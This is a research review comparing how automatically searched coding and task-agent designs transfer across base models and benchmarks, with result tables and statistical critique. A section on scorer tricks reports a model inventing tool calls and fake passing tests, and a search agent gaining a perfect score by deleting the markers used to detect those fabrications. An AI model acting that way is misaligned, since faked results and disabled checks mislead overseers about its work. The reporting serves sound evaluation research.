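| Execution model | Initial agent | Two designs found with GPT | Two designs found with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% | 83.3% and 85.0% | 86.7% and 86.7% (native) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 77.5% and 75.0% (native) | 79.2% and 76.7% |

In the four comparisons, the transferred agents solved 2, 4, 5 and 2 more tasks than the initial agent. No single gain is statistically significant, since the largest is 4.2 percentage points and each has a standard error of between 3 and 4 points. If each result were an independent coin toss, all four would be positive one time in 16. But the two results for each model share a baseline, so one unlucky run of the initial agent could raise both gains. At these success rates, an experiment would need about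 1,400 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points.

On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the GPT designs averaged half the gain of the native designs. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the DeepSeek designs beat the native ones by two tasks each. That difference is also within the noise, but a design from elsewhere can beat a native one, since the native design is only what one search found.

The two searches used different instructions as well as different models. Yang and colleagues told GPT to produce an agent with "greater ability to improve agents, including itself", and told DeepSeek to produce one with greater ability to solve tasks. They also gave DeepSeek extra advice, such as to favour changes that help in ordinary work. If the DeepSeek designs really are better on both models, the instructions may be the reason.

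Even the native results involve a change of model, because the searches ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro and the cheaper models were used only in the final tests. The searches therefore could not fit the designs to either execution model's test scores, whereas the Polyglot design was selected for its results with o3-mini. This may be why the exchange did no visible harm.

SWE-bench Verified was probably the least informative benchmark for testing the designs on each other's models, because they gained at most 5 points there even with their original models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the tool-building GPT design raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 43.8% to 55.1%. Because this gain is larger, running that design with DeepSeek V4 Flash would show more clearly whether the improvement transfers.

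These searches were also cheap, which weakens the usual reason for wanting designs to transfer. Yang and colleagues spent $6.52 on the GPT search and $4.03 on the DeepSeek search, excluding the final tests. At that price, someone with a new model can search again and compare the result with the old design.

### Twenty-two tests of designs for GPT-4.1 mini

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest set of cross-model tests. It presents a system that lets a coding agent edit and test another agent's code within a fixed budget. Every search used GPT-4.1 mini as the execution model and either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2-Codex as the designer model, with up to eight rounds of evaluation. Ursekar and colleagues ran each search three times and tested the best resulting design on other models.

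The designs come from four benchmarks. GAIA has questions that require several steps and tools, and SimpleQA has short factual questions. TAU-Bench Retail simulates customer service for a shop, and GPQA is the graduate-level science benchmark from Meta Agent Search. The table gives each design's gain over the initial agent in percentage points, with a dash where Ursekar and colleagues did not run the combination.

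| Benchmark and designer model | GPT-4.1 mini (search) | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +13 | +7 | – | −6 | +5 | +8 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.2-Codex | +2 | −3 | – | −2 | −8 | −1 |
| GPQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +5 | +2 | −5 | – | +4 | −7 |
| GPQA, GPT-5.2-Codex | +10 | +6 | +3 | – | – | – |
| SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +11 | +2 | – | 0 | – | – |
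| SimpleQA, GPT-5.2-Codex | +1 | +1 | – | +2 | – | – |
| TAU-Bench Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +34 | +24 | +22 | – | – | – |
| TAU-Bench Retail, GPT-5.2-Codex | +4 | −3 | −2 | – | – | – |

Of the 22 tests on new models, 12 show a gain, 9 show a loss and one shows no change. The average gain is 2.2 points, but it comes almost entirely from one design. Without the two large results on TAU-Bench Retail, the average gain is 0.15 points.

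That retail design is a clear success. It raised GPT-4.1 from 55% to 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 59% to 81%, gains of about 4 standard errors each even if the results are independent. These gains are 71% and 65% of the 34 points the design gained with GPT-4.1 mini. Both shares are probably a little low, because the 34 points come from the best of three searches, which averaged 51%, only 13 points above the initial agent.

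Most of the other changes are too small to interpret. The test sets for these benchmarks have between 80 and 115 tasks, so a typical gain has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. In some cases, Ursekar and colleagues apparently ran the initial agent twice with the same model, and its score changed by 1 to 3 points. Half of the 22 changes are no larger than 3 points. Outside the retail results, only the loss of 8 points with Qwen3-30B on GAIA exceeds 2 standard errors if the scores are independent, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 22 tests.

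Some designs had little gain to transfer. The GPT-5.2-Codex designs for GAIA and TAU-Bench Retail gained 2 and 4 points with GPT-4.1 mini at best, and nothing or almost nothing on average over three searches. These two designs lost points in all six tests on other models. Ursekar and colleagues sensibly count this as a failure of the search rather than of transfer.

They conclude that gains persist in models of the same family as GPT-4.1 mini and are less reliable elsewhere, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-4.1 gained in six of its eight tests, while the other models gained in only six of fourteen. However, five of GPT-4.1's six gains are between 1 and 7 points, well within the noise, and the sixth is from the retail design, which helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost as much. Similarly, the GAIA design by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 7 points with GPT-4.1 and 8 with Qwen3-4B, a small model from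 another company.

Models also do not clearly benefit more from designs they wrote themselves. As the execution model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 22 points with its own retail design, but on GPQA it lost 5 points with its own design and gained 3 with GPT-5.2-Codex's. These few results agree with the Polyglot search, where having written the design did not help Claude benefit from it.

Prompts made up a large part of what was moved between models in these tests. After the first round of edits, VeRO's designer agents changed a prompt in more than half of their attempts, although they could also change tools and workflow. Ursekar and colleagues also tried GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method, letting it edit the same prompts, tool descriptions and parameters as VeRO's most restricted version. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA averaged 54% over five benchmarks, compared with 50% for the initial agents and 61%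 for the best VeRO configuration. The only designs they tested on other models came from the less restricted searches, so the mixed results in the table don't show whether it was the prompts or the code that suited only GPT-4.1 mini.

### New models on old tasks

Two searches with GPT-5.4 provide more recent tests on coding tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran their *Harness Compass* design with Claude Sonnet 4.6, again with extended reasoning turned off. They report results for the 50 search tasks and the 450 held-out tasks separately, so readers can compare the effect of changing the tasks with the effect of changing the model.

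| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 search tasks | 54.0% to 66.0% (+12.0) | 68.0% to 76.0% (+8.0) |
| 450 held-out tasks | 51.6% to 60.4% (+8.8) | 70.2% to 73.6% (+3.4) |

Changing only the tasks left 73% of the original 12-point gain, and changing only the model left 67%. Changing both left 28%, or 3.4 points. If the first two percentages multiplied, 49% would remain, or about 6 points. The measured 3.4 points is compatible with that, since the estimates of the gains on the 50 search tasks are very imprecise.

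The held-out gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 15 tasks. This is 1.6 standard errors by the paired rule and 1.1 if the results are independent, so a true gain of zero is possible. The gain is 39% of the design's gain with GPT-5.4 on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started from a much higher score, which left fewer unsolved tasks for any design to solve.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that their search learned reusable engineering improvements rather than fixes for one model. They add that the gains follow a similar pattern across repositories. However, they name Django, SymPy, Matplotlib, Astropy and pydata as improving with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not Sphinx or pytest, which improved the most with GPT-5.4. The overall gain is mildly encouraging, but the pattern across repositories adds little evidence that the improvements transfer.

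In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report more consistent transfer for AHE, which brought no average gain on new tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They searched on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, which raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. Then they ran the initial agent and the best design on the same tasks with three other models and two other reasoning settings.

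DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10.1 points (from 51.7% to 61.8%), Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 6.3 (from 56.2% to 62.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 5.1 (from 36.5% to 41.6%). GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 points at both medium and extra-high effort. These gains are 32% to 138% of the gain on the original base model.

The standard error of each gain is about 5 points for one run per task, or 3.7 for two independent runs. Only the gain with DeepSeek V4 Flash is near or above 2 standard errors. The five gains average 5.2 points, which is between 2 and 3 standard errors if they are independent, so the design probably helps several models. The larger gains are with other companies' models, the opposite of what one would expect from Ursekar and colleagues' conclusion about model families.

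Surprisingly, the gain falls from 7.3 points to 2.3 when only the model's reasoning effort changes. Lin and colleagues suggest that the step and time limits suited the high setting. Selection is another likely cause, because the 77.0% is the best score from ten rounds on the same tasks. If ten designs were equally good, the highest-scoring one would appear 4 to 5 points better than it was, assuming the usual correlation between scores. That could explain most of the difference. The runs on the other models were not used to select the design, so their gains may be a better measure of its value than the 7.3 points.

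Lin and colleagues conclude that the design does not depend on one provider's models or one depth of reasoning. The conclusion about providers is reasonable for these 89 tasks, but the one about reasoning depth is based on two gains of about two tasks each.

These results are also consistent with AHE's failure on new tasks. Suppose a design contains a note on installing a certain package, and three of the 89 tasks need that package. The note would help DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini as much as GPT-5.4, but would be useless on tasks that don't involve the package. A test that changes the model but keeps the search tasks cannot detect this kind of overfitting. When Lin and colleagues kept GPT-5.4 and moved AHE's design to SWE-bench Verified, it gained 0.4 points (from 75.2% to 75.6%), about 5% of its original gain.

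For AHE, transfer to a new benchmark was harder than transfer to a new model. In *Harness Compass*, the two kinds of change were about equally harmful, though its new tasks came from the same benchmark, which makes transfer easier. Both results go against the expectation that a search with one model and many tasks should produce designs that transfer better to new tasks than to new models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot results fit the expectation better, though they come from two designs. The design from the Python-only search transferred well to other programming languages, while the design from the search on all six languages lost almost all of its gain with Claude.

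### Gains and retained shares by model

The table below leaves out VeRO designs that gained less than 10 points with GPT-4.1 mini, because their shares would be too unstable. The 200% in the first SelfSearch row is also unstable, because it is the ratio of an average of three extra tasks to an average of one and a half.

In 24 of the 28 model pairs, the discovered design beat its baseline with the new model, and in 15 it kept at least half of its original gain. Only four of the 24 gains exceed 2 standard errors when the scores count as independent and repeated answers to one task count as a single answer. These are the two for the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench Verified design and the two for VeRO's retail design.

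| Design and benchmark | Tasks in the comparison | Gain with the search's execution model | Gain with other models (retained share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, ARC, first-ranked, against Self-Refine | Also used to pick the design | GPT-3.5: +7.0 | Claude Haiku −1.3 (−19%); GPT-4 +7.0 (100%); Claude Sonnet −0.6 (−9%) |
| Meta Agent Search, ARC, third-ranked, against Self-Refine | Also used to pick the design | GPT-3.5: +6.0 | Claude Haiku +3.4 (57%); GPT-4 +14.0 (233%); Claude Sonnet +9.0 (150%) |
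| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | Apparently the search tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New): +30.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet +40.5 (135%); o3-mini +10.0 (33%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | Mostly new | o3-mini: +16.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) +1.3 (8%); Claude 3.7 Sonnet +1.2 (7%) |
| SelfSearch, SWE-bench Verified, average of two GPT designs | New | GPT-5.6 Luna (final tests only): +1.3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash +2.5 (200%) |
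| SelfSearch, SWE-bench Verified, average of two DeepSeek designs | New | DeepSeek V4 Flash (final tests only): +5.0 | GPT-5.6 Luna +2.9 (58%) |
| VeRO, TAU-Bench Retail, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | New to each search | GPT-4.1 mini: +34 | GPT-4.1 +24 (71%); Claude Sonnet 4.5 +22 (65%) |
| VeRO, GAIA, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Also used to pick the design | GPT-4.1 mini: +13 | GPT-4.1 +7 (54%); Gemini 2.5 Flash −6 (−46%); Qwen3-30B +5 (38%); Qwen3-4B +8 (62%) |
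| VeRO, SimpleQA, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | New to each search | GPT-4.1 mini: +11 | GPT-4.1 +2 (18%); Gemini 2.5 Flash 0 (0%) |
| VeRO, GPQA, by GPT-5.2-Codex | New to each search | GPT-4.1 mini: +10 | GPT-4.1 +6 (60%); Claude Sonnet 4.5 +3 (30%) |
| Harness Compass, SWE-bench Verified | New | GPT-5.4: +8.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 +3.4 (39%) |
| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2 | The search tasks | GPT-5.4, high effort: +7.3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash +10.1 (138%); Qwen 3.6 Plus +6.3 (86%); Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite +5.1 (70%); GPT-5.4, medium effort +2.3 (32%); GPT-5.4, extra-high effort +2.3 (32%) |

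## Which changes carry over, and why

When discovered designs were moved to a new base model, their gains ranged from −46% to 233% of the original. The scores do not explain this spread, but the designs are readable code, so examining what they changed might. A change can help an agent in several ways, each of which gives a different reason to expect the change to carry over.

| Kind of edit | Example | Should carry over if | Should lose its value if |
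|---|---|---|---|
| Repair to a tool | Replacing a few lines instead of a whole file | The new tasks need the same operation | The model has another way to do it |
| Extra attempts and a choice among the answers | Writing three repairs and submitting one | The attempts differ and some test can tell good from bad | The attempts all fail in the same way, or no useful test exists |
| Step that offsets a model's weakness | Deleting tool results that the model invented | The new model has the same weakness | The new model lacks it |
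| Wording or facts fitted to a set of tasks | Rules for reading one test program's output | The new tasks share the format | The format changes |

These kinds of changes overlap. Letting an agent replace a few lines instead of rewriting the whole file repairs a tool, but it helps most with a model that makes mistakes when it copies long files.

### The best design for SWE-bench Verified

Zhang and colleagues print the code changes behind their two best Darwin Gödel Machine agents. The agent from the search on SWE-bench Verified differs from the initial agent in six ways:

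1. It rejects a repair that changes nothing or only test files, and tries again.
2. It can view a chosen range of lines in a file.
3. It edits a file by replacing one exact string with another. The command that overwrote whole files is gone.
4. When a conversation gets too long for the model, it replaces all but the last two messages with a summary and carries on. Previously the model call failed with an error.
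5. It writes up to three repairs, runs the repository's existing tests on each, and has a model choose one.
6. Later attempts include the earlier repairs and their test results in the prompt. The best test score now decides, and the model only breaks ties.

Scores from the search roughly show where the gain came from. The agent solved 40.5% of the 200 tasks when it first had exact replacement, apparently before it could summarise its history or compare several repairs. So about 20 of the 30 points came with the better file tools and the check for empty repairs. The remaining 9.5 points are between 1.9 and 2.7 standard errors, and selection probably inflates both gains.

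The file tools are the best candidates for transfer. A model that has to reproduce a 2,000-line file to change one line can easily drop or alter something else, and the copy takes up space in the conversation. The tools should therefore help outside Django too, wherever a model has to change a small part of a long file and has no better way to do it. They should help less on Polyglot, where most solutions go into a single file that the agent writes from scratch.

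Extra attempts should help many models too, but they cost more. If three independent attempts each had a 40.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 79% of tasks. The final agent reached 50.0%, so either its attempts tend to fail on the same tasks or it often submits the wrong one. Existing tests can show that a repair broke something, but they usually can't confirm that it fixed a newly reported bug.

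The initial agent's code also made this procedure easier to find. It already contained functions for running a repository's tests and for having a model choose among several repairs, although the agent did not use them to solve tasks. The search connected these functions into a workflow that might have taken much longer to find from different starting code.

The summary routine detects an overlong conversation by searching the error message for two particular phrases, so it would never run with a provider that words the error differently. A model with a much larger context window would rarely need it.

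### One feature, two implementations

A change described as "better file editing" may not work, and Zhang and colleagues use two agents from the same search to show how much the implementation matters. The agent with exact replacement solved 40.5% of its tasks, while the one with finer-grained editing solved only 23.3%.

The weaker agent kept the command that overwrites a file and added options for editing by line number or by replacing a piece of text. Its code has two obvious problems. Replacing a piece of text changes every occurrence in the file, whereas the exact-replacement tool returns an error if the string occurs more than once. The weaker tool also rejects any edit that substantially changes the first three or last three lines of the file, so an agent that tries to add a function to the end of a file will usually get an error.

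These faults would cause problems for any base model, so they support the idea that a good tool is useful in general. But the two agents differed in more than their editing tools. The agent with exact replacement had inherited line-range viewing from its parent, and apparently the check for empty repairs as well, while the weaker agent's editing tool was a direct modification of the original. Judging by the percentages, the weaker agent was also tested on 60 tasks and the other on 200. The gap of 17.2 points is about 2.7 standard errors, but some of it is due to the other changes.

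### The best design for Polyglot

The best Polyglot agent has a similar editing tool. It can view a range of lines, replace an exact string, insert text, undo an edit, and still overwrite a whole file. The agent makes up to three attempts at each exercise. After each attempt, it runs a fixed test command for the programming language and stops if all the tests pass. Otherwise, it resets the repository and starts again with a report on the failures.

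Parts of this loop are closely tailored to Polyglot. The code has separate rules for reading test results in Python, JavaScript and Rust. For C++, Go and Java, it counts strings such as "PASS" and "ok" anywhere in the output, so the word "token" would count as a passed test. The report on failures leaves out the code that caused them, so the model has to learn from errors in a program no longer in its context.

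One late edit made the tool slightly worse. The insert command used to place text before the chosen line but now places it after, so it can no longer add text above the first line of a file. The agent with this edit still won the search. Because a search scores whole agents, a useless or mildly harmful edit can remain alongside useful ones, and a good overall score doesn't show that each change helped.

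The Polyglot agent's editing tool can do everything that the SWE-bench agent's tool can. It is therefore puzzling that the Polyglot agent solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench Verified, when the other search had reached 40.5% soon after adding the same operations. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **The base model.** The Polyglot agent's code selects an OpenAI model for solving tasks. If Zhang and colleagues left that line alone, the test ran on o3-mini, which does poorly on SWE-bench Verified even with the native design, and the gain over o3-mini's own baseline was only 1.5 points.
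- **The old command.** The Polyglot agent can still overwrite whole files, so the model may have gone on doing so.
- **The test loop.** Most of the SWE-bench tasks in these experiments come from Django, which has its own test script. If the agent's fixed Python command fails there, the loop will treat every repair as a failure, make all three attempts and submit the last one.

Running the Polyglot agent's editing tool without its test loop, on a stated base model, would isolate the tool's effect. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence that editing tools don't transfer, because they were only one part of what was transferred.

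### The same tools without benchmark scores

If a separate search finds the same tools without using a benchmark, the tools are less likely to be tricks for that benchmark. SelfSearch is close to such a test because its agents revise themselves using only records of earlier revisions. In the GPT search, exact replacement appeared in the first generation of one line of revisions and the second generation of the other, and line-range viewing followed one generation later in each. Both DeepSeek lines added tools for searching, viewing and replacing text in their first generation.

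The agreement is impressive, but the four discoveries were far from independent. The two lines in each search share their records, including code changes, so one can copy from the other. Yang and colleagues also adapted their initial agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's and kept the command that replaces whole files, so both projects started with the same inconvenient tool.

The starting materials in the Darwin Gödel Machine contained strong hints of the improvement. The description of its initial editing tool states that it does not support partial viewing or edits. The shell tool's description recommends a command for viewing a range of lines. In the Polyglot search, the instructions for diagnosing failures used a parameter called "edit_line_ranges" as an example of how to define a tool.

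Models also learn in training what a coding tool normally looks like. The Darwin Gödel Machine's two main searches produced the same names for the replacement command, its old and new strings, and the range of lines to view. This is unlikely to be chance, so the names probably come from a convention in the models' training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' operations resemble existing interfaces for coding agents. Their designer models are also recent enough that their training data may include the Darwin Gödel Machine's published code.

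The best interpretation is that a capable model, asked to improve this particular agent, will soon replace its worst tool with a standard one. That change should transfer well, since tools become standard because they work in many settings. But an engineer could have added the same tool in an afternoon, so the agreement doesn't show that automated search finds general practices that people had missed.

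### Tools that strong models use but barely need

Yang and colleagues counted how often the final agents used their new tools, so readers can check whether a tool that carries over also raises the score. The table covers the 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Execution model and line of revisions | Tasks with exact replacement | Tasks with line-range viewing | Change in success rate | Change in cost on tasks that both agents solved |
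|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, new tools | 98.3% | 48.3% | +2.5 points | −8.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, changing plans | 100.0% | 55.8% | 0.0 points | −13.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, new tools | 96.7% | 43.3% | +5.0 points | −36.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, changing plans | 97.5% | 54.2% | +5.0 points | −19.7% |

One of the GPT agents used the exact replacement tool on every task but solved the same number of tasks as the initial agent. The tool carried over in the sense that the model used it, but lacking it was not why the model had failed the remaining quarter of the tasks.

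GPT-5.6 Luna seems to have already been working around the bad tool. In the initial agent it wrote only about 2,900 tokens per task, too few to rewrite many long files, so it was probably making small changes through the shell. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote about 20,500 tokens over 44 model calls per task in the initial agent, and 18,100 tokens over 33 calls with the new tools. A better tool can make a strong model cheaper to run even when it hardly raises the success rate.

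This is very different from the 20-point gain that came with better file tools and the check for empty repairs in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The initial agents are closely related, and all 120 tasks come from the 200 that Zhang and colleagues used. Yet the initial agent solved 75.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 81.7% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, far above the 50.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) reached on the 200 tasks with the best discovered design. Newer models apparently already have much of the ability that the search had to add for the older one.

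Yang and colleagues also gave their initial agent a library of instructions and a new loop for calling tools, and newer models may have seen more of the benchmark in training. Either could raise the starting score without any change in how well a model copes with bad tools.

Counting tool use also reveals edits that could not have helped. In each GPT line, four of the ten generations went into building or refining a tool for reading the records of earlier revisions, which matter only during the search. Neither final agent used the tool on any of the 269 tasks across three benchmarks.

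The new tools don't explain the largest gain in these experiments either. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the GPT agent from the line focused on new tools gained 11.2 points, while the other GPT agent gained 1.1. Yet the agent with the smaller gain used both exact replacement (on 38.2% of tasks, against 32.6%) and text search slightly more often. The difference in gains may come from the agents' instructions, how they used the tools, or luck, since 11.2 points is about 2 standard errors on 89 tasks.

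### Feedback and revision on ARC

A workflow step that makes up for something the base model does badly should help a stronger model less, while one that relies on something the base model does well should help it more.

Hu and colleagues found that a different design did best on ARC when they changed the model. Their explanation is that elaborate feedback made up for GPT-3.5's poor self-criticism, while better models could make good use of simpler feedback and more rounds of revision.

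The results for hand-made agents allow a partial check. The table shows how much three simple procedures improved on plain chain-of-thought on the same ARC puzzles.

| Procedure | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers, combined | +2.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Debate between instances of the model | −2.0 | −2.6 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| Self-Refine | +0.7 | +2.0 | +5.3 | +14.0 |

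Having the model repeatedly criticize and revise its answer added almost nothing with GPT-3.5 but 14 points with Claude Sonnet. Combining several answers helped every model by about the same small amount. These results fit the idea that revision depends on the model's ability much more than sampling more answers does, although only the 14-point gain is clearly larger than the noise.

GPT-3.5's reading comprehension results fit the same pattern. On DROP, Self-Refine scored 59.2, five points below plain chain-of-thought, so GPT-3.5 seems to have changed some correct answers to wrong ones. On GPQA, however, Self-Refine scored 2.4 points above chain-of-thought. That difference is within the margin of error, but GPT-3.5's self-criticism does not appear to be harmful in every case.

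These results don't prove that the elaborate feedback is why the winning design won, because Hu and colleagues compare whole designs that differ in many respects. A better experiment would swap the feedback system of one design into another and run both versions on all four models.

### Why Claude gained so little on Polyglot

The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot design may also make up for a weakness in the base model. It barely helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), but with it o3-mini solved 69 exercises instead of 32, close to the 72 that Claude solved without it.

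One could infer from the scores that the design makes o3-mini do things Claude does unprompted, such as running the tests, reading the errors and trying again. A loop that enforces these habits would be valuable to a model that lacks them but add almost nothing to one that already has them. Zhang and colleagues do not propose this explanation.

There are other explanations:

- The initial agent may have had a specific problem with o3-mini on Polyglot. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini did slightly better than Claude in the initial agent, so it was not a weaker coding model across the board. A misunderstanding about which file to edit, for example, could hold down its Polyglot score without any general lack of good habits.
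- The search selected for results with o3-mini, so the winner may suit that model's responses to particular prompts and error reports.
- The exercises that Claude fails may be ones that better tools and three attempts cannot solve.

The logs could help decide among these explanations. If the design supplies habits that Claude already has, then in the initial agent Claude should usually run tests and o3-mini should often stop without running them. The 37 or more exercises that o3-mini newly solved should also be mostly ones that Claude solves unaided. If the exercises Claude solves unaided are quite different, the similar totals are a coincidence.

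The SWE-bench design shows the opposite pattern, with a gain about four times as large for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as for o3-mini. Plausibly, the better programming model gains more because it makes better use of the improved file tools. GPT-5.6 Luna gained almost nothing from such tools, which suggests that this pattern holds only until a model can work well without them.

Zhang and colleagues note that better models have allowed simpler agent designs on current coding benchmarks, but argue that models cannot replace components such as advanced tools, parallel workflows, external memory and external verification. This seems right for operations a model cannot perform internally, such as running a program. It is less convincing for tools that only make existing shell operations more convenient, or for instructions to check its work.

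### Wording, facts and tricks for the scorer

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best designs consist mostly of code, whereas the designer agents in Ursekar and colleagues' VeRO experiments mostly edited prompts.

Prompt wording can carry over when it describes a sound practice, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. It is less likely to carry over when it corrects one model's tendencies. An instruction to be more thorough may help a model that stops too early but cause unnecessary work in one that already checks everything. Facts about a set of tasks, such as the location of a file in one repository, are useful to any model, but only on those tasks.

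Changes to an agent's code can also change the wording of its prompts. The Polyglot design contains code that adds advice to the next prompt, such as to deal with runtime errors first or to consider undoing recent changes. The advice is general, but it doesn't help a model that already works this way.

The best Darwin Gödel Machine designs contain no facts about particular repositories, but this is not solely a result of the search, since Zhang and colleagues had told the diagnosing model not to hard-code any.

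A smaller experiment by the same team shows what can happen when the score is easier to manipulate. When its context got very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate 150-round search to stop this. They scored each agent on three tasks, with a maximum of 2 points, and detected false tool calls using markers that the agent's code inserted at every real one.

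One line of agents got better at detecting imaginary calls, tried remedies such as deleting them from the model's output, and reached 1.67 out of 2 points. These changes would help another model only if it had the same fault. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 because it had removed the markers that the scoring code used to detect imaginary calls, so the model could still invent results.

The second edit would probably earn a high score with any base model, as long as the scoring method stayed the same, so changing the model would not protect against this kind of trick. A person had to read the code to find it.

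### Models trained inside one agent design

All of these searches keep the model's weights fixed, but the developers may already have fitted the model to an agent design. Developers usually train a coding model by having it attempt tasks inside some agent, then adjusting the weights to make successful sequences of actions more likely. Those sequences contain the tools' names, argument order and output format, as well as the agent's signal for finishing a task, so the model learns these along with the programming.

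In a different design, some of this training no longer applies. The model may call a tool that does not exist, leave out an argument, misread an unfamiliar error message or stop before submitting its work. It solves fewer tasks, although its knowledge of programming has not changed. DCAS, a study from August 2026, reports that models fine-tuned in one scaffold score much lower in others, while the scores of models without that training vary less.

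The comparison by Bjarnason and colleagues is more ambiguous. DeepSWE-preview scored only 3 points lower in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, the design it was trained in, while Devstral-2 scored 28.6 points lower in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent. Training in R2E-Gym may have helped DeepSWE-preview mainly by overcoming whatever made that design so hard for Devstral-2.

Training of this kind makes search results harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect of a new tool "depends heavily on the model's training and task context". If a model has been trained with an exact-replacement tool and a search happens to produce one, the gain will be large, partly because the model is already familiar with the tool. Another model with the same training would also gain, so the design would appear to transfer. A model trained with a different editing format might do worse with the new tool than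 with the old one.

Researchers could fairly easily measure how much familiarity matters by giving the exact-replacement tool's command and arguments unfamiliar names, leaving its behaviour unchanged, and running both versions on several models. If the scores stay the same, the gain comes from what the tool does. If they fall, the search has partly rediscovered the format the model learned to work in, and the design should carry over best to models that learned the same format.

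## Transfer of the ability to make improvements

A search can produce both an agent that solves tasks well and a better procedure for writing such agents. Researchers test whether the agent transfers by running it on new tasks and comparing scores. They test the procedure by giving it an untuned agent in a new field and measuring how much it can improve that agent in a fixed number of rounds. Either can transfer without the other. For example, an agent tuned to review papers may be useless at grading mathematics, but the procedure that tuned it, which reads past results and plans the next edit, may also work on a mathematics grader.

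The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent edits itself, but o1 decides what it should change, in a fixed diagnosis step. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that step and lets the search rewrite the improver as well as the agent.

### What a hyperagent can edit

A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent attempts the tasks, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including its own code. Initially, the task agent just sends the task to a model once and returns the reply. The meta agent starts with a shell, a file editor that can replace exact strings, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase.

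The search can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of model calls in either part. It cannot change the base models, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or the rule for drawing parents from the archive.

Making the improver editable made little difference on Polyglot. The median score over five runs rose 18.3 points, from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with a gain of 16.5 points for the Darwin Gödel Machine. An editable improver should matter more outside programming, where being good at the task does not make an agent good at editing code.

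Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore ran five 100-round searches, each on two other kinds of work at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. Median test accuracy in paper review rose from 0% to 71%, and the robotics score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

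The new domain was grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its accuracy is the share of solutions it grades the same as a human expert.

### Improvement after k attempts

The measure for this test is imp@k, short for improvement@k. A meta agent may write up to k new task agents, starting from a given one, and cannot edit itself along the way. Then

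imp@k = S(A\*) − S(A₀)

where S is the score on the test tasks, A₀ the starting task agent, and A\* the new agent with the highest validation score.

Suppose the starting agent scores 10% on the test tasks and the meta agent writes three new ones. They score 30%, 45% and 40% on the validation tasks, and 35%, 38% and 42% on the test tasks. The second agent has the highest validation score, so imp@3 is 38 − 10 = 28 points. Picking the third agent for its test score would give 32 points, but part of that gain could be luck.

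The measure counts a rise from 0% to 10% the same as one from 70% to 80%, although the second is usually harder. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it harmless when all methods have the same starting point.

### From paper review and robotics to mathematics

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five searches. They chose the one whose descendants improved on it most and soonest, rather than the one with the highest score:

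growth score = average over descendants of (descendant's score − own score) × 0.6^d

Here d is the number of generations between the two agents, so a 10-point improvement counts as 6 points in a child and 3.6 in a grandchild. The choice was based only on scores from paper review and robotics, so it cannot inflate the result in mathematics.

Each transferred hyperagent then had 50 rounds to write a mathematics grader. Further runs combined the transferred task agent with the initial meta agent, or the transferred meta agent with the initial task agent. The median starting score was at or near 0% in every condition.

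| Transferred part | imp@50 in each of five runs, in points | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

With both parts transferred, the median test accuracy was 63.0%, with a 95% interval from 54.0% to 63.0%. There were only five runs, and the interval is their full range, but the worst of them beat the best run from the initial hyperagent by 41 points. If the two groups were equally good, every transferred run would outscore every run from the initial hyperagent in only about one in 252 experiments. All the runs share the same 100 test tasks, which adds a standard error of about 5 points to any one score, too little to explain a gap this large.

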